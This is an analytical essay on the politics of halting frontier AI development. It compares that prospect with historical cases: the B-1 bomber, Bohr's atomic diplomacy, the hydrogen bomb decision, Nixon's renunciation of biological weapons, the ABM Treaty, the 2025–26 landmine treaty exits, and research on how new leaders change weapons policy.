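The Air Force's bombers show how a project can outlast a decision to stop it. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to cut spending on the B-70 bomber because missiles would do its job more cheaply. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Curtis LeMay, defended it, but the heads of the Army, Navy and Marines had doubts. The administration asked Congress for $220 million for the B-70, Congress provided $400 million, and the administration refused to spend the extra. The Air Force still got two aircraft for research. It went on studying possible successors, and in 1970 the government chose the company that became Rockwell International to develop the B-1.

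The Air Force planned to have 244 B-1 bombers. President Jimmy Carter cancelled production in June 1977, when each aircraft was expected to cost about $100 million. He had concluded that older B-52s carrying cruise missiles could do the job for less. But he let testing continue, and the fourth prototype made its first flight in 1979. Rockwell, the manufacturer, had spread the work among more than 5,000 suppliers in 48 states, which gave nearly every senator a local reason to care about the aircraft. In 1980 Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a new bomber that could enter service by 1987. Ronald Reagan ordered 100 B-1s in October 1981, for $20.5 billion.

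Nick Kotz's *Wild Blue Yonder* (1988) tells this largely as a story of officers, contractors and politicians keeping their project alive. Michael Brown's *Flying Blind* (1992), a scholarly history of American bomber programmes, gives more weight to strategy. There were strategic reasons to want a bomber in 1981. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, the B-52s were getting old, and the stealth bomber then in secret development would not be ready for about a decade, although Carter's officials had seen it as a reason to skip the B-1.

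Both explanations seem necessary. Fear of the Soviet Union helped elect a president who wanted more bombers, and the testing, the suppliers and the Air Force's persistence ensured that a design was nearly finished when he took office. Carter's decision still had a large effect, since the Air Force got fewer than half the aircraft it had planned, years behind schedule.

A similar halt in AI would be easier to reverse. The first of Reagan's B-1s flew three years after he ordered them, but an AI company that kept its engineers and chips during a halt might restart a training run within weeks. Dispersing the staff and dismantling the data centres would make the halt last longer, but the companies would fight much harder to prevent it.

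### What now depends on AI

AI has much more money behind it than the B-1 did. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts American firms' spending on AI in 2025 at $490 billion, about 1.6 per cent of the American economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. The 92 per cent figure exaggerates how much growth depended on AI, because the United States imported much of the equipment and some of the money would have gone into other things without the AI boom.

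A president who ordered a halt would have to worry about a recession and a fall in share prices. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in January 2025 the release of a cheap model by the Chinese company DeepSeek took about $589 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's value in a single day. A treaty restricting the sale and use of advanced chips would probably alarm investors more. Pension funds own many of these shares, so the losses would reach voters who have never thought about superintelligence.

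The companies already use their economic importance to influence policy in Washington. According to JPMorganChase, leading AI firms argue that limits on exports and investment reduce the revenue they need to stay ahead. The bank thinks this argument and China's control of critical minerals both reinforced the Trump administration's turn away from such limits. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on AI exports two days before it was due to take effect.

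This stake could shrink without any argument about safety. JPMorganChase, a bank with its own interest in the boom, found in May 2026 that the productivity gains meant to justify the spending had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. Investors may cut back if those gains never appear, but if they do, far more businesses will rely on AI and oppose anything that might interrupt its progress.

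National plans also give officials a stake in continuing AI development. Under the American plan of July 2025, agencies are to speed up innovation, remove obstacles to power plants and data centres, and secure supply chains. China's 2017 plan set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and its latest five-year plan adds the goals of self-reliance in chips and the use of AI throughout the economy. An official whose job is to meet such a target has little reason to welcome a halt, whatever the president or the party leadership now believes.

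A halt would affect the American and Chinese plans differently. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet on the most capable models, and the Chinese one as a bet on using good-enough models widely. A limit on training new frontier systems would undermine the core of the American plan, but Chinese factories could keep using the AI they have. Chinese agencies might therefore resist such a limit less than American ones. They would probably resist MIRI's stricter terms much more, because foreign monitoring of chips would conflict with China's drive for self-reliance.

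Armed forces are also becoming attached to AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched a service offering commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff. As officers build their routines around these tools, they will want better versions, much as pilots wanted better aircraft.

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is partial evidence of this attachment. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and Anthropic had not offered to stop building more capable ones, so it is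 little evidence of how the Pentagon would react to a halt. But it does suggest that one company cannot easily impose limits when a competitor is ready to replace it.

### Why AI companies are not missile contractors

The US government was the only customer for the Minuteman missile and the B-1 bomber, so work on them would have ended if Congress and the president had stopped paying. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI firms are together worth at most $800 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what American firms spent on AI in 2025. Cancelling them would hardly slow frontier development, so a president who wanted to stop it would need new laws or emergency powers. Congress can obstruct her by not acting, which is easier than obstructing a president who wants to end a weapons programme.

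The heads of several leading AI companies called in 2026 for a slower pace, whereas missile makers did not ask Congress to buy fewer missiles. A company that fears its competitors may sincerely want a limit that applies to every company. It could also go on selling its existing models during a halt, and a leading company would keep its lead. Nvidia and the firms that build data centres would have less reason to accept a limit, because they earn money from expansion. Advocates should therefore not treat the industry as a single opponent.

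Local support for data centres may also be weaker than it was for the B-1. A bomber factory employs thousands of people for years. A data centre employs many people during construction but far fewer afterwards, and its neighbours may blame it for higher electricity bills. A senator might lose fewer votes by limiting data centres than by closing an aircraft plant, but could still lose the support of wealthy donors and investors.

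The information problem is at least as bad as it was in 1961. The Arms Control Association points out that governments often get their technical assessments from organizations that would profit from an alarming answer. AI companies know more about their unreleased models than any government does, and they can profit from alarming people about China and from reassuring them that the companies' own models are safe. A president who wanted to check either claim would need inspectors who had their own access to the models and a budget that did not depend on the companies.

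Such an agency could also help restraint last. Its staff would have careers in inspection, its directors would defend their budget, and its laboratories would bring jobs to some congressional districts. Allison's model implies that it would resist closure much as the Air Force resisted losing its bombers. An advocate who has convinced a president might therefore be wise to ask for a permanent inspection agency while she is still convinced, even if Congress will not yet agree to a halt.

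## When advisers argued against a weapon

In 1939 Einstein and Szilard urged President Roosevelt to look into a new weapon. Other advisers have asked leaders to give a weapon up, share control of it or accept a limit on it. Surviving records of what some of these leaders said at the time help show whether a leader rejected the argument, or accepted it and went ahead for other reasons.

### Bohr and the atomic bomb

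The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British and American project to build an atomic bomb. He worried most about what would happen after the war. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the project's Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was sure the wartime alliance would not last. Bohr expected an unprecedented arms race, partly because he thought building a bomb would be much easier for other countries in ten or twenty years.

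Niels Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project before they had a working weapon, and to propose international control of atomic energy. He did not suggest handing over the designs. He thought an early offer would build more trust than one made after the bomb had been used.

Winston Churchill met Niels Bohr for about half an hour in London on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his own scientific adviser, and Bohr, who was notoriously hard to follow, never got his main point across. Churchill thought the new weapon was just a bigger bomb and would not change the principles of war. Bohr tried again in writing six days later. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) described the bomb project's progress and warned of how the bomb could change relations between countries.

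President Roosevelt saw Bohr that August and listened sympathetically, according to the CERN Courier. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, they agreed in a secret note that the idea of telling the world about the bomb, to bring it under international control, "is not accepted". The note's third paragraph, printed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

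Churchill had never believed Bohr's premise, so the argument did not persuade him. Roosevelt's view is harder to judge. He may only have been polite to Bohr, or he may have agreed and then given way to Churchill. He does not seem to have told his officials about the note. After Roosevelt's death, his officials had no authentic copy, and Churchill had to send them a photograph, as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* records.

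Both men also had an interest in secrecy. The war was still going on, and the same note promised that their countries would collaborate fully on atomic weapons after Japan's defeat. Britain would therefore share a monopoly, which would be worth less if Stalin knew the bomb was coming.

Stalin already knew about the project because his spies had got inside it. Telling him would have given away much less than Churchill supposed, but Stalin might still have rejected international control. In *Beria’s Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945), the Soviet security chief Lavrenty Beria reported that he had sent a group to Bohr in Denmark under a false pretext. He chose Bohr partly because Bohr was known to favour the free exchange of science.

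Bohr's idea had more success than his meetings did. On 30 September 1944, less than two weeks after Hyde Park, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, wrote a memorandum on the international handling of the bomb (cited in Turchetti's history of hopes for sharing atomic information). In 1946 the United States, which by then had bombs while the Soviet Union had none, proposed international control at the United Nations. The Americans wanted inspection to begin before they gave up their bombs, the Soviet government wanted the bombs given up first, and the talks failed.

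### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some American physicists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort.

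Oppenheimer chaired the advisers, who met at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that the United States had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, since the same report urged the Commission to study how to make more material for atomic bombs and to develop battlefield versions.

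Six of the eight wanted the United States to commit itself never to build the Super, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge against it.

The six also argued that an American project would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its existing atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test.

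The heads of the armed forces disagreed. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and said that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. The scientists had not claimed that it would, but the two groups differed on how badly off the United States would be without the weapon. In the earlier payoff example, that judgement strongly affected how much a leader had to trust her rival before holding back.

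Truman also heard from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, quotes McMahon's warning that if Russia got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage.

There was also a practical case against the Super. Paul Fine, on the Commission's staff, calculated that unless the bombs were very large, they would devastate hardly more area than atomic bombs made with the same materials and plants. The Soviet test had made officials want the Super but did not change what it could do. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, complained that the military had seen no need for such a weapon before the test was announced on 23 September and still could not say what it was worth.

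The scientists then lost their chance to reply. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the committee's views. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, wanted to show it to Oppenheimer, but Truman considered it confidential advice to him. McMahon's committee heard only military witnesses at its main policy hearing, and he told his colleagues that the scientists had gone beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. Hewlett and Duncan think the scientists did lose some of the protection that technical advisers normally enjoy by raising those objections.

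On 31 January 1950 Lilienthal went to the White House with the secretaries of state and defence. Truman told them that the United States should never use these weapons but had to make them because of Russian behaviour. According to an account published by Oxford University Press, Truman asked "What the hell are we waiting for?" and the meeting lasted seven minutes.

Truman seems to have accepted much of what the scientists said about how terrible the weapon was, but he still preferred to build it. Their argument therefore failed at the second of the five steps, where a leader has to want restraint despite the rival. He was also under political pressure at home to build it. Communists had just won the civil war in China, a senator had mentioned the Super on television, and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought pressure from Congress had made delay impossible. The exposure of Klaus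 Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, probably played no part, since the commissioners learned of it two days after the decision. It may have influenced Truman's secret March order for an all-out effort, described in a separate essay in The New York Review of Books.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a more advanced one in November 1955. The scientists who advised against the weapon had underestimated the Soviet Union, doubting it would do this within a decade. Herbert York, the first director of the second American weapons laboratory, nevertheless argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their advice had been basically sound. In November 1952 the United States also exploded an ordinary atomic bomb about as powerful as the 1953 Soviet weapon, so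 delaying the hydrogen bomb would not have left it helpless.

However, Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The scientists' technical doubts also faded after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the work. Advisers who oppose a weapon because it may not work risk losing the argument when someone finds a better design.

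### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, six months after his government ordered a review of it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had opposed such weapons for years, was among those who argued for ending it. He knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision* lists a paper on the Geneva Protocol of 1925 that circulated privately that September. The protocol bans the use of gas and germs in war, and the United States had still not ratified it.

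Critics of the programme argued that germs act slowly, depend on the weather and might spread in ways nobody could control. They also pointed out that the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon apparently agreed with the last point. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would never use germs, and would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

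Nixon gave up biological weapons even though, as *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The article rejects one popular explanation for his decision, a 1968 accident that killed 3,000 sheep in Utah, because that accident involved nerve gas. A more plausible explanation, it argues, is that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon with which hostile countries could offset the American nuclear arsenal. On that view, the United States had more to lose than almost any other country if the weapon spread, and the critics were asking for something already in its interest.

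A case study summarized by the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Critics were attacking Nixon over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Renouncing biological weapons let him answer some of that criticism while he continued to use both chemicals.

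Nixon could also act alone, without trusting Moscow or inspecting anything, because American security did not depend on the Soviet Union giving up the weapon too. The later treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which kept a secret programme, but that programme did not give Washington a strong reason to restart its own.

The best evidence that argument had influence comes from a smaller decision about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The November announcement left it unclear whether the Army could keep making them. A paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" circulated privately in January 1970, and in February Nixon renounced toxins too. American interests had changed little in those three months, although the government would have had to settle the question even without the paper.

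### Missile defence

In the 1960s American experts tried to convince both Washington and Moscow that missile shields would worsen the security dilemma. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shield that can stop 100 warheads costs $10 billion, and the other side can add 100 warheads for $3 billion. The other side will add the warheads, and both countries will have spent heavily to end up as vulnerable as before. A shield could also make a crisis more dangerous, because its owner might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles the other side had left.

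The experts first tried to persuade their own president. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that Lyndon Johnson met Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, the military chiefs and several current and former science advisers to discuss a defence system. The chiefs wanted a system to protect the population from a Soviet attack, but McNamara later said that the scientific advisers had unanimously opposed one.

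At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara then tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had made that case to Soviet leaders. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". An American summary of the talks, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, shows that he was "still shocked" by an earlier speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem. He also believed the Americans wanted to limit only defences, and Johnson had to assure him they wanted to limit offensive weapons too.

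The setting may have made things worse. A few weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American counterpart that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately rather than over lunch in front of so many people. Dobrynin had found his own private talk with McNamara much more convincing. He also hinted at a long argument inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement raised technical points that a diplomat could not answer.

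McNamara had not fully won the argument at home either. In a speech that September, he explained why a large missile defence would be futile, but announced a small one, supposedly directed at China. Talks with the Soviet Union were due to begin in 1968, but Johnson called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. They began under Nixon in November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptor missiles per site. Satellites could monitor compliance because a missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build.

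### How experts carried the idea

Political scientists call a network of experts an "epistemic community" if they share beliefs about how some part of the world works and about what governments should do. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) set out the concept for a special journal issue, and *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applied it to the ABM Treaty.

No two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one would start or how to prevent it. Adler argues that they relied instead on theories and models supplied by a group of American scientists and strategists. Members of the group developed the theory of arms control around 1960. Some of them took government jobs, and politicians made some of their ideas policy. The ideas also reached the Soviet Union through official talks and through meetings between scientists. By 1972, each side's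 leaders expected the other's to understand why limits on missile defence made sense.

Adler describes the group as a collection of factions that shared enough ground to oppose common rivals. These divisions may help explain why the hydrogen bomb's critics failed in 1949, although they included some of the most distinguished physicists in the country. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey were also distinguished scientists, and they wanted the bomb, so Truman could choose which experts to believe.

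A simpler explanation of the ABM Treaty is that missile defence was expensive and did not work very well. Attackers could confuse it with decoys or overwhelm it with extra warheads, and by 1970 the United States was putting several warheads on each missile. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and began shutting it down within months, though the treaty allowed it to continue. It would probably have kept the site running if it had thought missile defence was valuable.

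The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow and continued its research, which suggests that the theory had only partly persuaded Soviet leaders. They may have signed mainly because they feared that the Americans would build a better system. But cost and technical weakness explain only why a country might not build a shield, not why two rivals would each ask the other to stay undefended. Adler's account of how the idea developed and spread helps explain that.

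Supporters of the treaty also did not have to agree on a reason for it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes: reducing the influence of groups that profit from arming, making the weapons themselves less likely to start a war, and gaining an advantage over an aggressive rival. It argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its supporters could present it as serving all three. An official who had no interest in stability could still support it because it stopped a Soviet programme.

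Adler's work interests some people concerned about AI. *Linkpost*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it as evidence that communities of experts can greatly influence powerful institutions. The example is encouraging, but critics of superintelligence lack an advantage those experts had. Soviet engineers could use missiles and radars they already had to work out for themselves whether extra warheads would defeat a shield.

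The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from it to build defences against smaller nuclear powers. By then, American officials expected more from the technology and feared Russia less.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. A campaign by charities and mine survivors helped bring it about and won the Nobel Peace Prize. The campaigners' evidence remains strong, as civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded landmine casualties in 2023, according to a commentary on ReliefWeb.

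On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because, they said, threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland soon joined them. Campaigners urged the states to stay, and in June the treaty's president received an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. Ten days later the three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal (Human Rights Watch, 2025, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*).

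Withdrawal from the Ottawa landmine treaty takes effect six months after a state gives notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland left on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). Poland, which had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016, left on 20 February, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

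The five governments need not have changed their minds about what mines do to civilians. Russia had never joined the treaty, so the five had always accepted a limit that their most dangerous neighbour did not. This was tolerable while they thought they were unlikely to be invaded, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they thought it more likely.

Critics say mines would add little to these countries' defences. The ReliefWeb commentary suggests that the governments mainly wanted to show they would use every means to resist an attack. If so, evidence that mines are ineffective would not have changed their minds, because leaving the mine ban treaty showed their resolve whether or not they laid any mines.

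Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty, so fear of Russia does not explain everything. Norway had hosted the negotiations in 1997 and had long promoted the treaty, so its government had more reason to defend it. Norway's border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Perceived military value | Rival's behaviour | Ability to verify | Time taken |
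|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Very high | Already spying on the project | None yet | Leaders refused within four months |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Disputed, but officials feared being without it | Had just tested an atomic bomb | Good for tests, poor for laboratory work | Truman decided in three months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Largely unknown | Poor, but not needed to stop alone | Six-month review |
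| Missile defence, 1967–72 | Doubtful and falling | Building a shield, but willing to talk | Good, by satellite | Five years from Glassboro |
| Landmines, 2025–26 | Rising | Had invaded a neighbour | Irrelevant, since Russia was outside the treaty | Nine to eleven months to leave |

Governments accepted limits when they thought the weapon added little to what they already had, and refused or abandoned them when they feared a rival. Verification mattered less consistently. The United States gave up biological weapons without it, and the five European states left a treaty they could have continued to comply with.

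The factors in the first two columns are hard to separate, because a rival's behaviour affects how valuable a weapon seems. American officers saw a need for the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test, and Baltic ministers reconsidered landmines after the invasion of Ukraine. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

The cases are also an unusual sample. Historians write about Bohr because he was a great physicist who met Roosevelt and Churchill, and about the ABM Treaty because it was signed. They seldom write about weapons that officials quietly dropped after reading a memorandum, or the many letters that leaders never answered. The record therefore cannot show how often such arguments succeed.

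An argument can also easily get credit for a decision that a government had other reasons to make. Nixon might have given up biological weapons without Meselson, and the superpowers might have decided that missile defence cost too much, even without any theory of stability. Advisers may still have affected when these governments acted and how far they went, as the toxins decision suggests. There is much less evidence that advisers turned a government against a weapon it believed it needed.

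Frontier AI today looks most like the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Officials expect it to be extremely powerful, a capable rival is working on it, and the experts disagree. Oppenheimer's committee could point to a stock of atomic bombs that would still deter an attack. An advocate making the same case about superintelligence would have to show that nuclear weapons could deter a state that had it, as James Fearon expects. Katzke and Futerman's comparison with a coup or a loss of control suggests another argument, since a technology that endangers its owner might come to look more like biological weapons, though Nixon already had a weapon he trusted more when he gave those up.

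## New leaders or changed minds

Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons ten months after he succeeded Lyndon Johnson, who had kept the programme going. Critics of the programme may have changed Nixon's mind, or he may simply have been easier to convince than Johnson. A policy change is a conversion when it comes from people in office changing their minds, and a replacement when it comes from new people taking office. Advocates of restraint in AI have limited time, and whether they should devote it to present leaders or to their possible successors depends partly on which kind of change is more common.

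### Separating the two effects

Suppose each member of a legislature has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly she favours restraint. After an election, 80 per cent of the members remain, and their average score has risen by 0.05. The other 20 per cent have been replaced by people who score 0.4 higher. Changed minds have raised the legislature's average by 0.04 (0.8 × 0.05), and new members have raised it by 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4). Replacing a fifth of the members therefore accounts for two-thirds of the increase.

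Replacement can also work against an advocate. If the newcomers scored 0.4 lower than the people they replaced, the average would fall by 0.04 even though the advocate had persuaded some people.

The sum doesn't account for a legislature's voting rules. The US Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, so a rise in support from 50 senators to 62 would not be enough. The sum can also miss persuasion outside the legislature. If an argument about AI convinced voters, who then elected new members, the sum would count the change as replacement even though the argument caused it.

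### What happens when a leader dies

New leaders often take office because something else has changed, such as the economy, which makes it hard to isolate a leader's own effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths is close to random. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared the country's economic growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether the difference was unusual for that country.

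The changes in growth were larger than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six leaders, raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. They found a clear effect in autocracies but could not detect one in democracies. When Franklin Roosevelt died, for example, his own vice-president took over, and Congress and the courts stayed as they were.

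Among autocracies, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and undetectable in countries with them. A change of leader might therefore matter less in China, which has a powerful ruling party. But the two groups contained only 9 and 15 leaders, and China is one of the most striking cases of the effect. Its growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent after he died in 1976.

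Economic growth is very different from arms policy. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil conflicts after a leader's death and found none, though wars are so rare that the study could have missed an effect. *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that their method shows that leaders matter in general but gives little information about any particular leader.

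### New leaders with new supporters

In a 2015 paper, Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll studied changes in foreign policy using countries' votes in the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2008. They distinguished a change of leader from a change in the groups whose support keeps a leader in power. Those groups usually stay the same when a prime minister hands over to a party colleague, but they change when an opposition leader wins an election. Countries' votes shifted when the supporting groups changed, more so in non-democracies than in democracies.

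In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended the research to changes of leader from 1918 to 2018. They examined alliances, trade and economic sanctions as well as UN votes (Rice University, *New Rice book*). They conclude that democracies have more consistent foreign policies because elections and policymaking rules give new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course. In *Book Talk*, Mattes (2023) argued that this was true even of the United States under Obama, Trump and Biden.

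A government gives up very little when it casts a UN vote, so a new leader can change the country's votes much more easily than its weapons programme. But research that tracks a leader's supporters can miss a dramatic change, such as the one under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came from the same party as every Soviet leader before him.

### Who starts a nuclear programme

Leaders' earlier lives seem to affect their decisions about nuclear weapons. In *When Leaders Matter* (2013; journal version 2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 to see whether those who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected former rebels to value national independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk.

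In one statistical model, a former rebel has nearly a 25 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4 per cent for another leader in the same circumstances. Both figures are higher than usual because they assume that the leader has not yet spent any years in office without a programme. The gap in the raw data was smaller but still large. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.4 per cent of their years in office, compared with 2.2 per cent for other leaders.

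Countries with violent histories might be more likely both to have former rebels as leaders and to want nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz allowed for recent civil wars and coups, and compared leaders of the same country, and the link between former rebels and nuclear weapons remained. They could not rule out every such explanation, since a country may choose an old independence fighter when it is most worried about its independence. Britain and the United States both built nuclear weapons without a former rebel in charge.

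The research covers starting or continuing a nuclear programme and excludes countries once they have a bomb, so it cannot show what makes a leader give up the bomb. It does show that the longer leaders had governed without a nuclear programme, the less likely they were to begin one. If leaders settle their approach to a major technology early, an advocate has the best chance of influencing it before they take office or soon afterwards.

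### New leaders who end nuclear programmes

The political scientist Rupal Mehta, summarising the research on how nuclear programmes end in Good Authority's *Why did Iran make a nuclear deal now?*, counts 36 countries that began nuclear weapons activity and 27 that stopped. In 14 of the 27, a new leader had taken office less than 12 months before the negotiations that ended the programme began. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) also reports statistical evidence that a change of leader makes a country more likely to stop.

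Leaders change often, so some of the 14 cases must be coincidences. In Jones and Olken's data, a typical country changed leaders roughly every four or five years. At that rate, about six of the 27 negotiations would have begun within a year of a change even if new leaders made no difference. The actual number is well above that, although one of the 14 cases was Italy, which changed governments almost every year for decades.

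A new leader can abandon a programme without admitting a mistake, because someone else started it. But most of the governments in Mehta's research that stopped had also accepted American rewards, such as military or economic aid, in place of sanctions. Her dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, links rewards to reversal and finds that sanctions and military force may make it less likely. An Air University Press review of her later book, *Delaying Doomsday*, says she came to favour combining rewards with pressure. A change of leader may therefore offer a better chance to strike a bargain than to win an argument.

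Iran was her current example when she wrote in 2015. Hassan Rouhani had become president in 2013 and negotiated limits on the nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, although the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, stayed in power and was openly pessimistic about a deal. In 2018 another new leader, Donald Trump, withdrew the United States from the agreement. New leaders do not always want to reverse policy. Kim Jong Un took over North Korea in 2011 and continued his father's nuclear programme.

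### Gorbachev

Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, aged 54, after three elderly leaders had died in less than three years. He then accepted deep cuts in nuclear weapons and let the Soviet Union's eastern European allies go their own way. These changes came partly from having a new leader, but he had not planned all of them when he took office, so he must also have changed his mind about some of them.

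The political scientist Janice Gross Stein called Gorbachev an uncommitted thinker and a motivated learner. He had spent much of his career on farming and party affairs and had few fixed opinions about security. He also wanted to move money from the armed forces to the civilian economy, which gave him a reason to look for new ideas. He consulted experts who thought the Soviet Union could be safe with fewer weapons, tried some of their suggestions and learned from the results.

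In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista traced several of these ideas to scientists from opposing sides of the Cold War who had met one another. In 1986, for example, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for American scientists to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed that foreigners could monitor a test ban from Soviet soil, something earlier Soviet leaders had resisted.

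Scientists also helped with the dispute over Reagan's planned missile shield. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev refused to cut missiles unless Reagan confined work on the shield to the laboratory. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield cheaply and did not need to make arms cuts depend on stopping it. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and that December the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned those missiles.

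In a 2000 article in *International Security*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth disputed this emphasis on ideas. They argued that Soviet growth had been slowing for years, that the armed forces took an enormous share of the economy, and that the country was falling behind because it was cut off from international production. Many Soviet conservatives also accepted that the country had to reduce its commitments. On this view, experts gave Gorbachev reasons for a retreat that the economy would soon have forced on any leader.

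The economic argument explains why Gorbachev was willing to listen better than it explains when the retreat began. The economy was already in trouble under his two predecessors, who did not make comparable concessions. Economic pressure alone also does not explain why he separated the missile treaty from the shield. He probably needed both the pressure and the advice, and neither had much effect until he was in office.

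The Soviet armed forces were a burden on the economy, whereas American and Chinese officials currently expect AI to make their countries richer. A leader as open-minded as Gorbachev would therefore have much less reason to look for arguments in favour of stopping.

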